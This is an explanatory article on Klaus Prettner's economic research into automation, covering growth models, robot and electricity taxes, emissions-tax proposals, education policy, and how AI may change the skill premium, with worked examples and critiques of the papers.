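# Klaus Prettner on robot taxes, education and sharing the gains from automation

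## Prettner's account of what automation does to wages and incomes

Klaus Prettner is a macroeconomist at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU) who studies growth, inequality and automation. He received his doctorate from the University of Vienna in 2009 and his habilitation (the qualification for a professorship in Austria and Germany) from the Vienna University of Technology in 2014, according to WU Vienna's *The labor market of the future* (2022). Before joining WU, he worked at the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart, where he developed the growth model behind most of his later policy views. He and various co-authors have since written about robot taxes, education, social insurance and ways to give workers a share of capital income.

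Prettner and his coauthors base their work on a distinction between two kinds of capital. Traditional capital means machines, assembly lines and buildings, which make workers more productive. Automation capital means robots, 3D printers and software that do workers' tasks in their place. A self-driving truck, for example, replaces the driver that an ordinary truck needs. Automation capital is fairly new on any large scale. Geiger, Prettner and Schwarzer (2018), in *Automatisierung, Wachstum und Ungleichheit* ("Automation, Growth and Inequality"), estimate that the world had about 3,000 working industrial robots in 1973 and more than 1.8 million in 2016.

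### The model

Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, added automation capital to the standard textbook model of growth, Robert Solow's, in which an economy accumulates capital out of its savings. Output Y is

Y = K^α (N + P)^(1−α)

Here K is traditional capital, N is the number of workers and P is automation capital. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to traditional capital, and economists often set it at about one third. Because P is added to N, automation capital is a perfect substitute for labor, and one unit of P does the work of one worker.

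If firms compete for workers, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That gives the wage:

w = (1−α) (K / (N + P))^α

The wage therefore depends on how much traditional capital there is per worker or robot. It rises when firms buy more assembly lines, since each worker or robot has more capital to work with, and falls when firms buy robots instead, since the same assembly lines are shared among more of them. Output per human worker (Y/N) rises in both cases because Y grows and N doesn't change.

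Suppose α = 1/3 and an economy with 100 units of traditional capital and 50 workers adds 50 units of either traditional or automation capital.

| | Starting point | 50 more units of traditional capital | 50 units of automation capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Output per worker | 1.26 | 1.44 | 2.00 |
| Wage | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Labor share | two thirds | two thirds | one third |

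The robots raise output far more than the assembly lines do, but they still leave workers worse off. The last row shows the labor share, the part of national income that goes to wages and other pay for work. In this model it equals (1−α) N/(N + P), so it shrinks whenever P grows. In Solow's original model it is a constant, 1−α, which economists long thought described the facts well. Geiger and colleagues point out that a constant share no longer fits, because the labor share fell in both Germany and the United States between 1970 and 2015.

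Total output in the example rises from 63 to 100 when the robots arrive. The 50 workers together earn 33 instead of 42, and the owners of capital receive 67 instead of 21. If the workers owned all the capital in equal parts, each would have an income of 2.00 instead of 1.26, so every worker would be better off. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with workers who read *Das Kapital* at the lido while their personal robots do their shifts. In their view, who owns the robots is what matters in the end. Actual ownership is far from equal. By their figures, the richest 1% of Americans held about 22% of the country's wealth in the late 1970s and close to 40% in the years before 2018.

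The example holds K fixed, but investors would not keep it there. In the last column, a unit of automation capital earns 0.67, the same as a worker, while a unit of traditional capital earns only 0.33, so investors would stop buying assembly lines. Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, therefore require both kinds of capital to earn the same return. This fixes the ratio K/(N + P) at α/(1−α), which is one half when α is one third. In the example, investors would rearrange their 150 units into about 67 of traditional capital and 83 of automation capital. Output per worker would then be 2.12 and the labor share a quarter.

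The wage would stay at about 0.53, because more saving would buy robots and assembly lines in the same proportion, leaving each worker or robot with as much equipment as before. Output would be 0.79 × (N + P), so it would rise in proportion to N + P. In Solow's model, adding machines to a fixed number of workers raises output by less and less, so growth eventually needs new technology. Here saving can in effect add labor too, in the form of robots. If people save enough, output per person grows forever without technological progress, while the wage stays flat in the long run.

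Prettner estimated that this explains about 14% of the actual decline in the American labor share. But in that first paper he hadn't required robots and other machines to earn equal returns, and Heer and Irmen (2019) argued in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share* that this omission invalidated his main results. They reasoned that a robot and an assembly line are just two ways for a saver to store wealth, so both must earn the same return. When they added that condition, the model greatly overestimated the fall in the American labor share over the previous 50 years.

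Prettner's later papers impose equal returns (the 2018 paper with Geiger and Schwarzer already did), which deals with the logical objection but not the numerical one. The model explains either a seventh of the decline or far too much of it, depending on one assumption about investors, so it is a guide to the direction of the effect but a poor guide to its size. The most likely cause is the assumption of perfect substitution, since few real robots can do everything a worker does. Prettner and his co-authors relax that assumption in several later models, usually by letting robots fully replace only low-skilled workers.

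### Fewer workers, more robots

The equal-returns condition leads to the testable prediction that countries with slower population growth should build up robots faster. For a given total amount of capital, having one fewer worker shifts α units of it (a third of a unit in the example) from traditional capital to automation. Slower population growth also spreads a country's savings over fewer people, which adds to the effect. Robots are therefore a bad investment in Mali or Niger, where labor is abundant and wages are low, but a good one in Japan, South Korea, Germany or Italy.

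Abeliansky and Prettner tested this on 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, counting Canada, Mexico and the United States as one because they long reported their robots jointly. They used data on deliveries of industrial robots from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, and estimated the stock of robots per thousand inhabitants by assuming that a tenth of the stock wears out each year. They then averaged the data over three-year periods to smooth out the business cycle, and related the growth of robot density in one period to population growth and investment in the period before. This left 300 observations.

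Their preferred estimate compares each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries. The coefficient on population growth is −2.03, meaning that when population growth is one percent higher, the growth rate of robot density is about two percent lower. These are proportional changes, so a rise in population growth from 1% to 2% a year counts as a hundred percent increase. The coefficient stays negative across their other methods, but ranges from −0.54 in the simplest regression, where it isn't statistically significant, to −3.5 in the most elaborate. The result also holds when they drop the heaviest robot users, including Germany, Japan, South Korea and China, so a few aging industrial powers don't explain it alone. *Automation and population growth* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2023), the journal version, reports the same main estimate.

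This is decent evidence that labor scarcity leads to more use of robots. The regressions don't measure whether the robots then make up for the missing workers. Abeliansky and Prettner write only that automation "might help" aging countries avoid some of the economic damage.

### Robots and the gap between pay and productivity

The most direct test of the wage half of the model came in June 2026, from Prettner and four colleagues in Slovakia: Tomáš Oleš, Martin Lábaj, Erika Majzlíková and Dávid Hojdan. *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity* (Oleš, Prettner and colleagues, 2026) starts from a milder version of the theory, in which robots are close but imperfect substitutes for routine workers, such as those on assembly lines, while engineers, scientists and managers are hard to replace. In this version, robots always raise output per worker, and whether they also lower the routine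 wage depends on how good a substitute they are. Either way, Oleš and colleagues expect the gap between productivity and pay to widen.

They measure that gap as value added per worker divided by the real wage. This is roughly the inverse of the labor share, so in the worked example above it doubles from 1.5 to 3. Their data cover 23 European countries, with up to 14 sectors in each, from 1995 to 2020. They ask whether the gap is wider where there are more robots per worker, after controlling for permanent differences between countries and between sectors.

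The gap is wider where there are more robots per worker, but not by much. The coefficients run from 0.64 to 0.72 for all sectors and from 0.75 to 0.86 for manufacturing, and they change little when Oleš and colleagues control for outsourcing and for capital per worker. Because the outcome is the logarithm of the gap multiplied by 100, these coefficients mean that twice as many robots per worker goes with a gap about half a percent wider. Even a thousandfold increase, which is conceivable in a sector that had almost no robots in 1995, would go with a gap only 4 to 6 percent wider. Oleš and colleagues call the link "economically meaningful", which seems generous, since on these estimates robots contribute only a small part of the gap.

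A change in a European sector, such as a new labor law, might affect both its wages and its use of robots, making it hard to tell whether robots caused the change in wages. Oleš and colleagues therefore predict each sector's robot use from robot use in the same sector in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand, assuming that those trends reflect progress in robotics and are unrelated to European labor markets. The estimates for all sectors range from 0.62 to 1.00, but they are statistically significant only when larger sectors are given more weight. In manufacturing, three of the four estimates are close to 0.9, and the fourth is −0.70 but too imprecise to mean much.

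A further weakness is that these regressions can't include controls for individual years, because such controls would absorb nearly all the variation the method relies on. The results could therefore partly reflect anything else that rose across Europe along with robots. Oleš and colleagues advise caution about interpreting the results as causal, and that seems right.

### Why he would not slow automation down

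Prettner drew his conclusions from this work in an interview with the University of Economics in Bratislava, where he had been an affiliated researcher for two years. The interview is undated but probably took place around the middle of 2026, since he discusses the June 2026 paper and the project was just ending. He rejects any attempt "to slow down technological progress or to romanticize the pre-automation economy". He argues that automation raises productivity, spares people physically demanding or unhealthy work, keeps firms competitive and softens the effects of a shrinking workforce. WU Vienna had raised the last point in the headline of its 2022 summary of the demographic study, asking whether robots were the solution and not the problem.

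In 2018 Geiger and colleagues contrasted automation with globalization, which governments had largely steered through trade agreements. They thought automation could hardly be stopped, so policy would have to deal with its consequences.

Prettner worries most about how automation affects the distribution of income. He grants that job losses matter, but thinks the public debate dwells on them too much, because automation can change who gets the gains from growth even if employment holds up. Germany's experience up to 2016 fits that view. Geiger and colleagues note that the number of people in work there had risen by more than 40% since 1950 and kept rising as robots spread, although average annual hours per worker had fallen from about 2,400 to 1,350. In the interview, Prettner extends the concern to AI, which he expects to move income from labor to capital much as robots do, though it threatens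 a different group of workers. He also sees a political risk, because people who feel cut off from economic progress may turn to populism, which has serious economic costs.

His two conclusions conflict more than he acknowledges. In the equal-returns version of his model, workers in an aging country don't get the higher pay they could ordinarily expect from being scarce. Robots replace the missing workers, the wage stays at 0.53 however few workers are left, and the income the missing workers would have earned goes to whoever owns the robots. So the more fully automation solves the problem of a shrinking workforce, the more government policy on ownership, taxes and social insurance matters.

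Prettner also told the University of Economics in Bratislava that some risks of AI go well beyond economics. His examples included an international race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans in all relevant tasks, and the unsolved alignment problem of keeping such a system committed to improving human lives. He called for urgent research on both, but did not say whether they change his view that technological progress should not be slowed.

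## Robot taxes: the possible gains and his objections

A robot tax is a tax on firms' use of automation capital or on the income it earns. Bill Gates popularized the idea in a 2017 interview, suggesting a tax on the profits from labor-saving technology, on the robots themselves, or on both. Prettner began studying such a tax that year with Emanuel Gasteiger, an economist now at the Vienna University of Technology. Their model is the most favorable case for a robot tax in his work, but the gains in it are very small.

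### Why growth can stop

In Prettner's growth model, growth can continue forever because households save part of all their income, including the income from their robots. *A Note on Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2017) keeps the production side of that model but replaces its households with overlapping generations of people who save while working and live on their savings in retirement.

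Young adults in this model start with no assets, so they can save only out of wages. Each of them saves a fixed fraction of the wage w:

s = w β/(1+β)

Here β measures how much people value consumption in retirement compared with consumption now. If they discount the future by 2% a year, β is about 0.6 over a working life of 25 years, and they save 37.5% of their wages. Retirees spend all their savings and the return on them. Machines and robots wear out within a generation, so the next generation's only capital is what today's workers save.

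As in the original model, the wage stays at 0.53 once firms use robots. Savings per worker can't rise either, so the next generation starts with no more capital per worker than the last. The income from robots goes to retirees, who consume it. Gasteiger and Prettner describe automation as "digging its own grave" because growth then stops.

The journal version, *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2020; in print 2022), tests whether growth still stops under different assumptions. It does if people work for two periods instead of one, if they enjoy leaving bequests, or if robots are imperfect substitutes for workers. When parents care about their descendants' welfare, growth can continue, but at ordinary parameter values only if they care more about their children than about themselves.

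Gasteiger and Prettner stress that they don't consider stagnation the likely outcome of automation, or this model more realistic than the other. They want to show that two standard models, which usually give similar results about growth, give opposite results about automation because they make different assumptions about who saves. They call it an empirical question which assumption is closer to the truth. One figure that Geiger and colleagues cite counts against the extreme assumption that nobody reinvests capital income. The tenth of households with the highest incomes save about 40% of their income, and they also tend to own a lot of capital.

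### What the tax changes

In Gasteiger and Prettner's scheme, a firm that uses a robot pays the robot's owner a return R and the government an additional tax of τR. The government divides the proceeds equally among people of working age.

The effect on wages is easiest to derive with the simple production function of the 2017 version. Firms buy robots until one more robot adds as much to output as it costs, which is now (1+τ)R. A robot does the work of one worker, so the wage must equal the same amount:

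w = (1−α) (K / (N + P))^α = (1+τ)R

Traditional capital bears no tax, but savers will hold both kinds only if both pay them R:

α ((N + P) / K)^(1−α) = R

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new ratio of traditional capital to workers and robots:

K / (N + P) = α(1+τ) / (1−α)

Putting this ratio back into the wage equation gives

w = (1−α) [α(1+τ) / (1−α)]^α

The tax therefore multiplies the wage by (1+τ)^α. With α = 1/3, a 10% tax raises the wage by about 3%, from 0.529 to 0.546, because each worker or robot has more traditional capital to work with. Savers bear the cost, because the return on their capital falls by about 6%.

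Workers then save part of the higher wage and part of the transfer, which gives the next generation more capital. A tax that distorts investment can therefore still raise output, because moving income from retirees to workers increases investment when only workers save.

In 2017, Gasteiger and Prettner concluded that any tax rate up to 100% would raise income per person in the steady state, where the economy settles. They showed that the tax increases traditional capital per worker and inferred that output must rise as well. That does not follow, because each unit of that capital then has fewer workers and robots to operate it. The 2020 version omits the claim and uses a more general production function, in which robots are good but imperfect substitutes for workers. Gasteiger and Prettner solve this model numerically and find that low tax rates raise output per worker, though no rate restarts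 long-run growth. As the rate climbs, the falling return on savings discourages investment, and eventually wages, output and consumption decline.

In their main example, a tax rate of 55% is best for welfare. The best rate rises to 57% if robots are worse substitutes for workers and falls to 54% if they are better substitutes. These high rates bring very small gains. Steady-state output varies by less than 0.2% across the rates they plot, from zero to 400%, and the welfare gain at the best rate is worth only a few hundredths of one percent of output.

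The gains are so small mainly because robots make up less than half a percent of the capital stock in the example, so even a heavy tax on them changes little. In the simple version, the steady state contains no robots. With α = 1/3, firms start using robots only when each worker has half a unit of traditional capital, and workers who earn 0.53 and save 37.5% of it save too little to fund that much. Technology would have to be about two and a half times as productive as Gasteiger and Prettner assume before any robots appeared in the steady state. Their model therefore shows how a robot tax could help, but it gives little idea of how much one would help in an economy that relies heavily on robots.

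The comparison also leaves out people who have already retired when the tax begins. They live off the return on their capital, and the transfers go only to people of working age, so retirees who own robots would lose.

### Capital flight, distortion and slower growth

All these results assume a closed economy. In reality, a firm could move its robots to a country without the tax and export the goods back. In 2017 Gasteiger and Prettner compared this problem to the one facing a financial transaction tax. They thought there might be gains if all the rich countries in the OECD introduced the robot tax together. In the 2020 version they repeat that condition and add a warning that the tax may slow innovation. They still call it a potentially "valuable option for policymakers", but only for an economy in which people save as they do in the model.

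Between those two versions, Prettner took a more skeptical view in two papers with Niels Geiger and Johannes Schwarzer. *Die wirtschaftlichen Folgen der Automatisierung* ("The Economic Consequences of Automation", 2018) lists the robot tax as one way to let most people share in the gains. But the three think it makes sense only if every country adopts it, which for now seems to them "sehr utopisch" (very utopian). They compare it to the global tax on capital that the economist Thomas Piketty proposed in 2014. In both 2018 papers, they are more favorable to a progressive consumption tax, because consumption can't easily move abroad.

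Requiring a worldwide tax is stricter than requiring agreement within the OECD, and probably stricter than necessary. Gasteiger and Prettner wrote in 2020 that it would be sufficient for enough economically powerful countries to take part. The threat of relocation also varies by type of robot. A carmaker can move its welding robots abroad, but a self-driving truck has to use the roads where its customers are.

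The 2018 papers also object that a robot tax creates an allocative distortion, meaning output lost because a tax changes which inputs firms choose. Governments would accept this loss in order to redistribute income, when ideally they would use taxes and transfers that don't affect firms' choices. Geiger and colleagues concede that this ideal is elegant but of little practical help. They also allow that a robot tax could correct a distortion instead of creating one if replacing workers imposes costs on society that firms ignore, but economists don't agree on whether it does.

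Some evidence suggests that firms respond to such taxes. In 2018 South Korea, which has more robots per worker than any other country, cut its tax credit for large firms' investments in automation from 7% to 3%. A 2025 study by Svea Hotmann and colleagues treats the cut as a quasi-robot tax. The affected industries then installed fewer robots, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). ITIF, an American think tank, opposes robot taxes and sees the result as a warning. Both sides expect a robot tax to reduce the number of robots, but they disagree about whether workers gain enough to justify the lost output.

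João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles give the most direct answer to the distortion objection in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, a 2017 working paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2022. A standard result in tax theory holds that governments shouldn't tax the inputs firms use in production, because doing so distorts firms' choices. According to Gasteiger and Prettner's summary, Guerreiro and his co-authors show that a robot tax can still raise welfare despite this distortion, as long as automation is incomplete. That condition describes today's economies better than Prettner's benchmark, in which robots can replace any worker. However, their model is static, so it can't be used to answer the objection about growth.

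The more serious objection is that a robot tax could slow growth. Geiger and colleagues expect this to happen at first because firms would invest less, and later because productivity might improve more slowly. For the later effect, they rely on Prettner's work with Holger Strulik, in which a robot tax weakens the incentive to innovate and leaves future generations poorer. Even a tiny slowdown would outweigh the gains in the overlapping generations model. If annual growth were 0.01 percentage points lower, a 0.2% gain in output would disappear within 20 years.

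### Taxing the electricity that robots use

A robot tax also requires the tax office to determine what counts as a robot. Inspectors can count the industrial robots in a factory, but they can't easily measure a firm's use of an algorithm or establish who owns it. Prettner and three co-authors therefore ask, in *Electricity Use of Automation or How to Tax Robots?* (Gasteiger, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025), whether governments could instead tax the electricity that automation uses, since it is easy to meter.

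They add electricity to the growth model with automation. Each unit of traditional capital needs an amount e_K of electricity to run, and each unit of automation capital needs e_P. Firms pay for this electricity, including any tax on it, and both kinds of capital must again earn equal returns. A higher electricity tax then shifts investment from robots to traditional capital if

e_P / e_K > 1 + τ

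where τ is the rate of any robot tax already in place. Without one, the condition is simply that robots use more electricity per unit of capital than other equipment. An existing robot tax makes the condition harder to meet because the government bears part of any extra electricity cost, through lower robot tax revenue. If robots use less electricity than other equipment, the effect reverses and an electricity tax encourages automation.

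The result therefore depends on how much electricity robots use. Gasteiger and colleagues estimate that American manufacturing used 1.54 kilowatt-hours of energy per dollar of capital in 2018. They assume that an industrial robot costs $150,000, lasts 14 years and uses 21,915 kilowatt-hours a year, which comes to 2.05 kilowatt-hours per dollar over its life. They conclude that industrial robots probably meet the condition.

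This calculation is weak. It uses the middle of a price range from $50,000 to $250,000, but a robot that costs more than about $200,000 would use less energy per dollar than manufacturing capital. More seriously, the two figures seem to cover different periods. The manufacturing figure divides 20,500 petajoules, which looks like one year's energy use, by the value of the capital stock, while the robot figure adds up 14 years of consumption. Over one year, the robot uses only about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per dollar, a tenth of the manufacturing figure. The manufacturing figure also appears to include fuel that factories burn directly, which an electricity tax would miss. The calculation therefore doesn't show that robots meet the condition, and an electricity tax might even speed up automation.

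Even if the figures were right, an electricity tax would be a blunt substitute for a robot tax because it would also fall on other equipment. A tax of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about 41 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth of robots and 31 cents to each dollar's worth of other equipment. It would raise the cost of robots relative to other equipment by only about 10 cents on the dollar, while heavily taxing the assembly lines that make workers more productive. Gasteiger and colleagues don't model what the government does with the revenue, and they leave the effects on growth and welfare to later research.

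They say nobody yet knows whether the condition holds for AI. They cite an estimate that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that total doesn't show whether AI uses more electricity per unit of capital than other equipment. If AI uses less, a government that wanted to slow it down could tax it directly or cut the electricity tax. The cut would favor traditional capital, but it would also increase investment in both AI and traditional capital and raise total electricity use.

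An electricity tax doesn't prevent capital flight either. The model allows electricity to come from abroad but assumes that capital stays in the country, whereas in practice a company can build its next factory or data center where power is cheaper.

### A tax on emissions to pay for the transition

Prettner and eight co-authors, including Ana Abeliansky and the Harvard economist David Bloom, had already made a related proposal in June 2023 in *Fostering a sustainable digital transformation*, a column for the economics site VoxEU. They reject robot taxes there because they think it is unclear what would count as a robot when algorithms write texts, write code or choose which advertisements people see. They also expect such a tax to lower living standards by slowing the spread of productive technology.

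They consider a narrower "automation tax", which a firm would pay only when it replaced a worker with a machine. Research by the economists Luís Guimarães and Pedro Mazeda Gil (a co-author of the column) suggests that this would do much less harm to jobs and wages than a general robot tax. But machines usually take over only some of a worker's tasks, and a tax office would struggle to tell which dismissals were due to automation.

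Abeliansky and colleagues propose a higher tax on carbon dioxide emissions instead. Automation increases electricity use, and most countries still generate much of their electricity from fossil fuels, so the tax would make firms pay for some of the environmental damage. Part of the revenue would go to education, retraining, public jobs for displaced workers, and unemployment and health insurance. They hope compensating those who lose from automation would also reduce resistance to new technology. They do not specify how large the tax should be or how much it would raise.

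The column introduces the plan as a tax on "automation-driven emissions", but to tax only those emissions, a tax office would have to decide which machines count as automation. That would bring back the problem of defining a robot. A general carbon tax avoids this problem, but drivers and steelmakers would then pay for much of the retraining of displaced workers. The revenue would also shrink as electricity became cleaner, even if automation kept displacing people.

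Prettner has mostly been looking for a more workable tax base, though his view has also partly changed. In his papers, he never recommended a robot tax without conditions, and he raised practical objections from the start. His main objection until 2020 was capital flight. By 2023 it was the difficulty of defining a robot, which matters more now that software does so much of the automating.

But the two newer proposals have different aims. The column favors an emissions tax partly because it wouldn't target automation, while the 2025 paper recommends an electricity tax because it could hold back automation much as a robot tax would. If the electricity tax did hold back automation, it would cause the same loss of income for which the column rejects robot taxes.

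## Education and retraining: what they can and cannot do

Prettner recommended education and retraining years before he and his co-authors proposed an emissions tax to help fund them. In a 2018 paper on the economic consequences of automation, he and his colleagues call training a central way to keep inequality from rising. They mainly want workers to become better at adapting, and they don't want governments to rely on forecasts of which jobs will exist.

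### The advice of 2018

They advised young people to learn skills that were hard to automate, "zumindest derzeit noch" (at least for now). They listed the natural sciences, high technology, software development and teacher training at university level, and childcare, elder care and nursing below it. In a footnote, they conceded that market incentives worked against this advice, because many caring jobs paid poorly. They also wanted governments to retrain people whose work machines were taking over, and schools to prepare children to change occupation several times and keep learning throughout their lives.

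Retraining helps when there are vacancies that the unemployed lack the skills to fill, so it depends on the economy creating enough new jobs. Prettner and colleagues also warn that many occupations require long training or a particular talent, so some unemployment is likely in the short run even if the jobs exist.

The evidence available in 2018 came from studies of industrial robots. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots hardly hurt college graduates and had no measurable effect on people with postgraduate degrees, but they found no education group that gained. In Germany, by contrast, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that graduates gained, especially managers, engineers and scientists, while skilled machine operators lost pay and jobs.

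Workers with degrees also generally earned much more. In the United States in 2015, full-time workers with a master's degree or doctorate earned 2.25 times as much as those who had only finished upper secondary school. The ratio was 1.81 in Austria and 1.71 in Germany. Austrian workers with a bachelor's degree earned only 10% more than those who had only finished upper secondary school. These gaps probably overstate how much a degree would raise the pay of someone who wouldn't otherwise have studied, since graduates differ from other workers in more than their schooling.

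The paper also describes a limit to its own advice. More graduates make high-skilled labor less scarce, which lowers the skill premium (how much more high-skilled workers earn than low-skilled workers). But training does little to stop labor's share of national income from shrinking. If that share is falling, and perhaps even total wages, the result may be low wages that are distributed more equally.

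### When the choice to study depends on policy

The 2018 paper takes the theory behind this advice from a model that Prettner built with Holger Strulik, an economist at the University of Göttingen. In *The Lost Race Against the Machine* (2017), they assume that machines replace low-skilled workers and make high-skilled workers more productive. High-skilled workers either manage and engineer production or do the research that creates the machines. New machines raise the skill premium, which leads more people to study, and some of the new graduates invent more machines.

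The title echoes *Race Against the Machine*, a 2011 book by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who argue that new technology makes firms more productive while removing the need for many kinds of human labor. Prettner and Strulik try to put that idea into a growth model. In the models behind an earlier book, *The Race between Education and Technology* by Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, new technology benefits unskilled workers, but less than skilled ones. In Prettner and Strulik's model, low-skilled workers are "absolute losers", and faster growth makes inequality worse. When they fit the model to American data and let productivity growth decline, inequality still rises as long as growth stays above zero.

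People in the model decide once, when young, whether to get a degree. A person with learning ability a, which ranges from 0 to 1, must give up c/a − d of their free time to study, so a degree costs the least able an impossible amount of effort. They weigh this against the extra pay. Solving for the person who is just indifferent gives a threshold:

a* = c / (1 + d − v^m)

Here v is the low-skilled wage as a fraction of the high-skilled wage, and m is larger when people care more about future income relative to free time. Everyone above the threshold studies, so the share of graduates is 1 − a*. (The 2017 paper has a constant times v in place of v^m, which seems to be a slip in the algebra, but the direction of the effect and the limit are the same.)

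With the illustrative values c = 0.3, d = 0.2 and m = 1, 57% of people study if graduates earn twice as much as other workers, and 65% do if graduates earn three times as much. The share can't exceed 75% however large the premium gets, so a quarter of the population never gets a degree. Those people lose out to automation, but this result follows directly from the model's assumption about effort.

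Suppose the government taxes graduates and gives the money to low-skilled workers. Only the ratio of graduate to low-skilled income affects the choice to study. A flat tax on all wages would leave that ratio unchanged, but this policy lowers it. In the example, low-skilled workers earn 1 and graduates earn 2 before tax, and each graduate pays 0.23 in tax.

| | No policy | Policy, if nobody changes their choice | Policy, once people respond |
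|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates per 100 people | 57 | 57 | 44 |
| Tax per graduate | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Transfer per low-skilled worker | 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Low-skilled income | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

More than 40% of the intended transfer disappears because fewer people pay in and more people draw from it. The table also assumes that pre-tax wages are fixed, whereas they can change in the model. Low-skilled workers produce less when they have fewer managers and engineers to work with. If their wage fell by more than 0.18, the policy would leave them poorer than before. A lower wage would widen the pay gap again and lead more people to attend university, so the final loss would be smaller than the initial one. Over time, fewer graduates also means fewer scientists, slower growth and less income to tax.

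A robot tax also makes studying less attractive, even though graduates don't pay it directly. Machines make graduates more productive, so their wages fall when firms use fewer machines. Demand for researchers falls too, because the tax makes new machine designs less valuable. The transfer to low-skilled workers makes studying even less attractive. The journal version, *Innovation, Automation, and Inequality* (Prettner and Strulik, 2020), concludes that standard policy proposals can have unintended side effects on inequality, growth and welfare, whichever of the two taxes pays for them.

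How much of the transfer reaches the low-skilled depends on how many people are close to indifferent about studying, and the example assumes that many are. If a moderate change in pay wouldn't alter most people's decision about whether to study, the low-skilled would receive nearly all of the transfer, so the example doesn't show that redistribution always fails.

Education subsidies make studying cheaper, so more people do it, and the remaining low-skilled workers become scarcer. But if a progressive wage tax pays for the subsidy, it later takes back part of what students received. If a robot tax pays for it, the tax reduces demand for the skills the subsidy helps people acquire. WIFO's *Policy Challenges in the Race Against the Machine* (2019) reports that Prettner's simulations of robot taxes, progressive wage taxes and education subsidies, which he presented in Vienna in July 2019, gave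 a "differentiated picture". Subsidies also don't directly help people who can't get a degree at any price, and these are the workers machines replace.

The model excludes retraining because nobody in it can study after starting work. It therefore supports the 2018 advice about educating the young but can't be used to test the advice about displaced workers or lifelong learning.

### What better schools add

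In Prettner and Strulik's model, a degree turns a low-skilled worker into a high-skilled one, but spending more on schools doesn't make anyone better at their job. Angelini, Niemann and Röser (2024) build on this model in *Fiscal policy and human capital in the race against the machine*, but they let public spending on basic education make all workers more productive, while spending on universities benefits only graduates.

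Tax revenue spent on transfers reduces inequality, but revenue spent on education can increase it, because graduates benefit from both stages of schooling and other workers from only one. When Angelini and colleagues fit the model to American data, a higher labor tax raises both growth and inequality, because its main effect is to pay for education, while a higher robot tax lowers both. Raising the two taxes together can produce faster growth and less inequality, but in their model this is possible only because education spending makes workers more productive.

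In the Konstanz model, the best policy starts with a large cut in the robot tax and a higher labor tax to replace the lost revenue. This encourages research and automation while the skill premium is still fairly small. As machines improve and the premium grows, the government gradually raises the robot tax and lowers the labor tax. Guerreiro and his co-authors find the opposite pattern in the 2022 version of their paper. Their best robot tax eventually falls to zero because it mainly protects older workers who chose their occupation before automation arrived, and those workers retire. In the Konstanz model, the wage gap that justifies the tax keeps widening.

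The best robot tax also depends on who pays for universities. If the government pays for most of higher education, as in much of Europe, the best tax is positive, since it makes graduates give something back for their publicly funded degrees. If students mostly pay for their own education, as in the United States, the best tax is zero. So the recommended path of first cutting and then raising the tax may suit Austria or Germany better than America, even though it was fitted to American data.

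Angelini and colleagues reach more definite conclusions about subsidies than Prettner and Strulik. In their model, paying people to attend university doesn't raise total welfare if spending per pupil and per student stays the same. It can raise welfare if spending on basic education also adjusts, and it does more good if the government can target people who wouldn't otherwise have studied. Even then, the money has to come from the labor tax, because a subsidy funded by a robot tax always lowers welfare.

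That is a problem for the popular idea of taxing robots to send displaced workers' children to college. It is less of a problem for the 2018 advice, which never tied education to a robot tax. But it suggests that governments should improve schools before they pay more people to stay in education.

### When machines can do graduates' work

All these results assume that automation replaces low-skilled workers and helps high-skilled ones. Prettner and Strulik knew that AI might automate some high-skilled jobs, but they left this out for simplicity and wrote that including it wouldn't change their main results. A year later, Prettner and colleagues expected AI to reach the highest skill levels, which no earlier wave of automation had done. But they considered any account of its effects speculative and still advised people to study.

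Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, drop the old assumption. In their model, robots P compete with low-skilled workers L_u, and AI, written G, competes with high-skilled workers L_s. Each pair produces its own kind of task:

U = [b₁ L_u^θ + (1−b₁) P^θ]^(1/θ)

S = [b₂ L_s^φ + (1−b₂) G^φ]^(1/φ)

Firms combine these low-skill tasks U and high-skill tasks S with traditional capital K:

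Y = K^α [b₃ U^γ + (1−b₃) S^γ]^((1−α)/γ)

The b's are weights. The exponents θ, φ and γ measure how easily one thing can replace another: robots for low-skilled workers, AI for high-skilled workers, and one kind of task for the other. With wages set as in Prettner's original model, and for given numbers of workers, the skill premium is proportional to

U^(θ−γ) × S^(γ−φ)

More AI raises S. This lowers the premium if φ is greater than γ, meaning that AI can replace graduates more easily than low-skill tasks can replace high-skill ones. AI always competes directly with graduates, but it also makes high-skill tasks cheaper, which shifts some demand away from low-skill tasks. The first effect is stronger when φ is greater than γ. More robots instead raise U, which raises the premium if θ is greater than γ.

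The same formula implies that a tax on industrial robots would narrow the pay gap, whereas a tax on AI would widen it by protecting graduates' wages. A government that applied the Konstanz recommendation to automation in general could therefore increase the inequality it was trying to reduce.

In their simulation for the United States, Bloom and colleagues assume that φ is 1/2 and γ is 1/3, so the condition holds. Without AI, graduates earn twice as much as other workers. This ratio falls to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of industrial robots, to 1.62 when the two are equal and to 1.52 when AI is worth twice as much.

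The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The stock of robots in the simulation is worth $17.3 billion, so an equal amount of AI comes to only about $300 for each of the country's 58.4 million high-skilled workers. It is hard to see how so little AI could cut the premium by a fifth. With $1 trillion of AI and everything else unchanged, the premium would disappear under the same formulas. These magnitudes come from weights that Bloom and colleagues chose rather than estimated. They stress that their main result holds for any weights, and they call for better estimates of how easily AI replaces workers. They also note that more robots would offset part of the effect, and that AI hardly changes the premium if φ and γ are close together.

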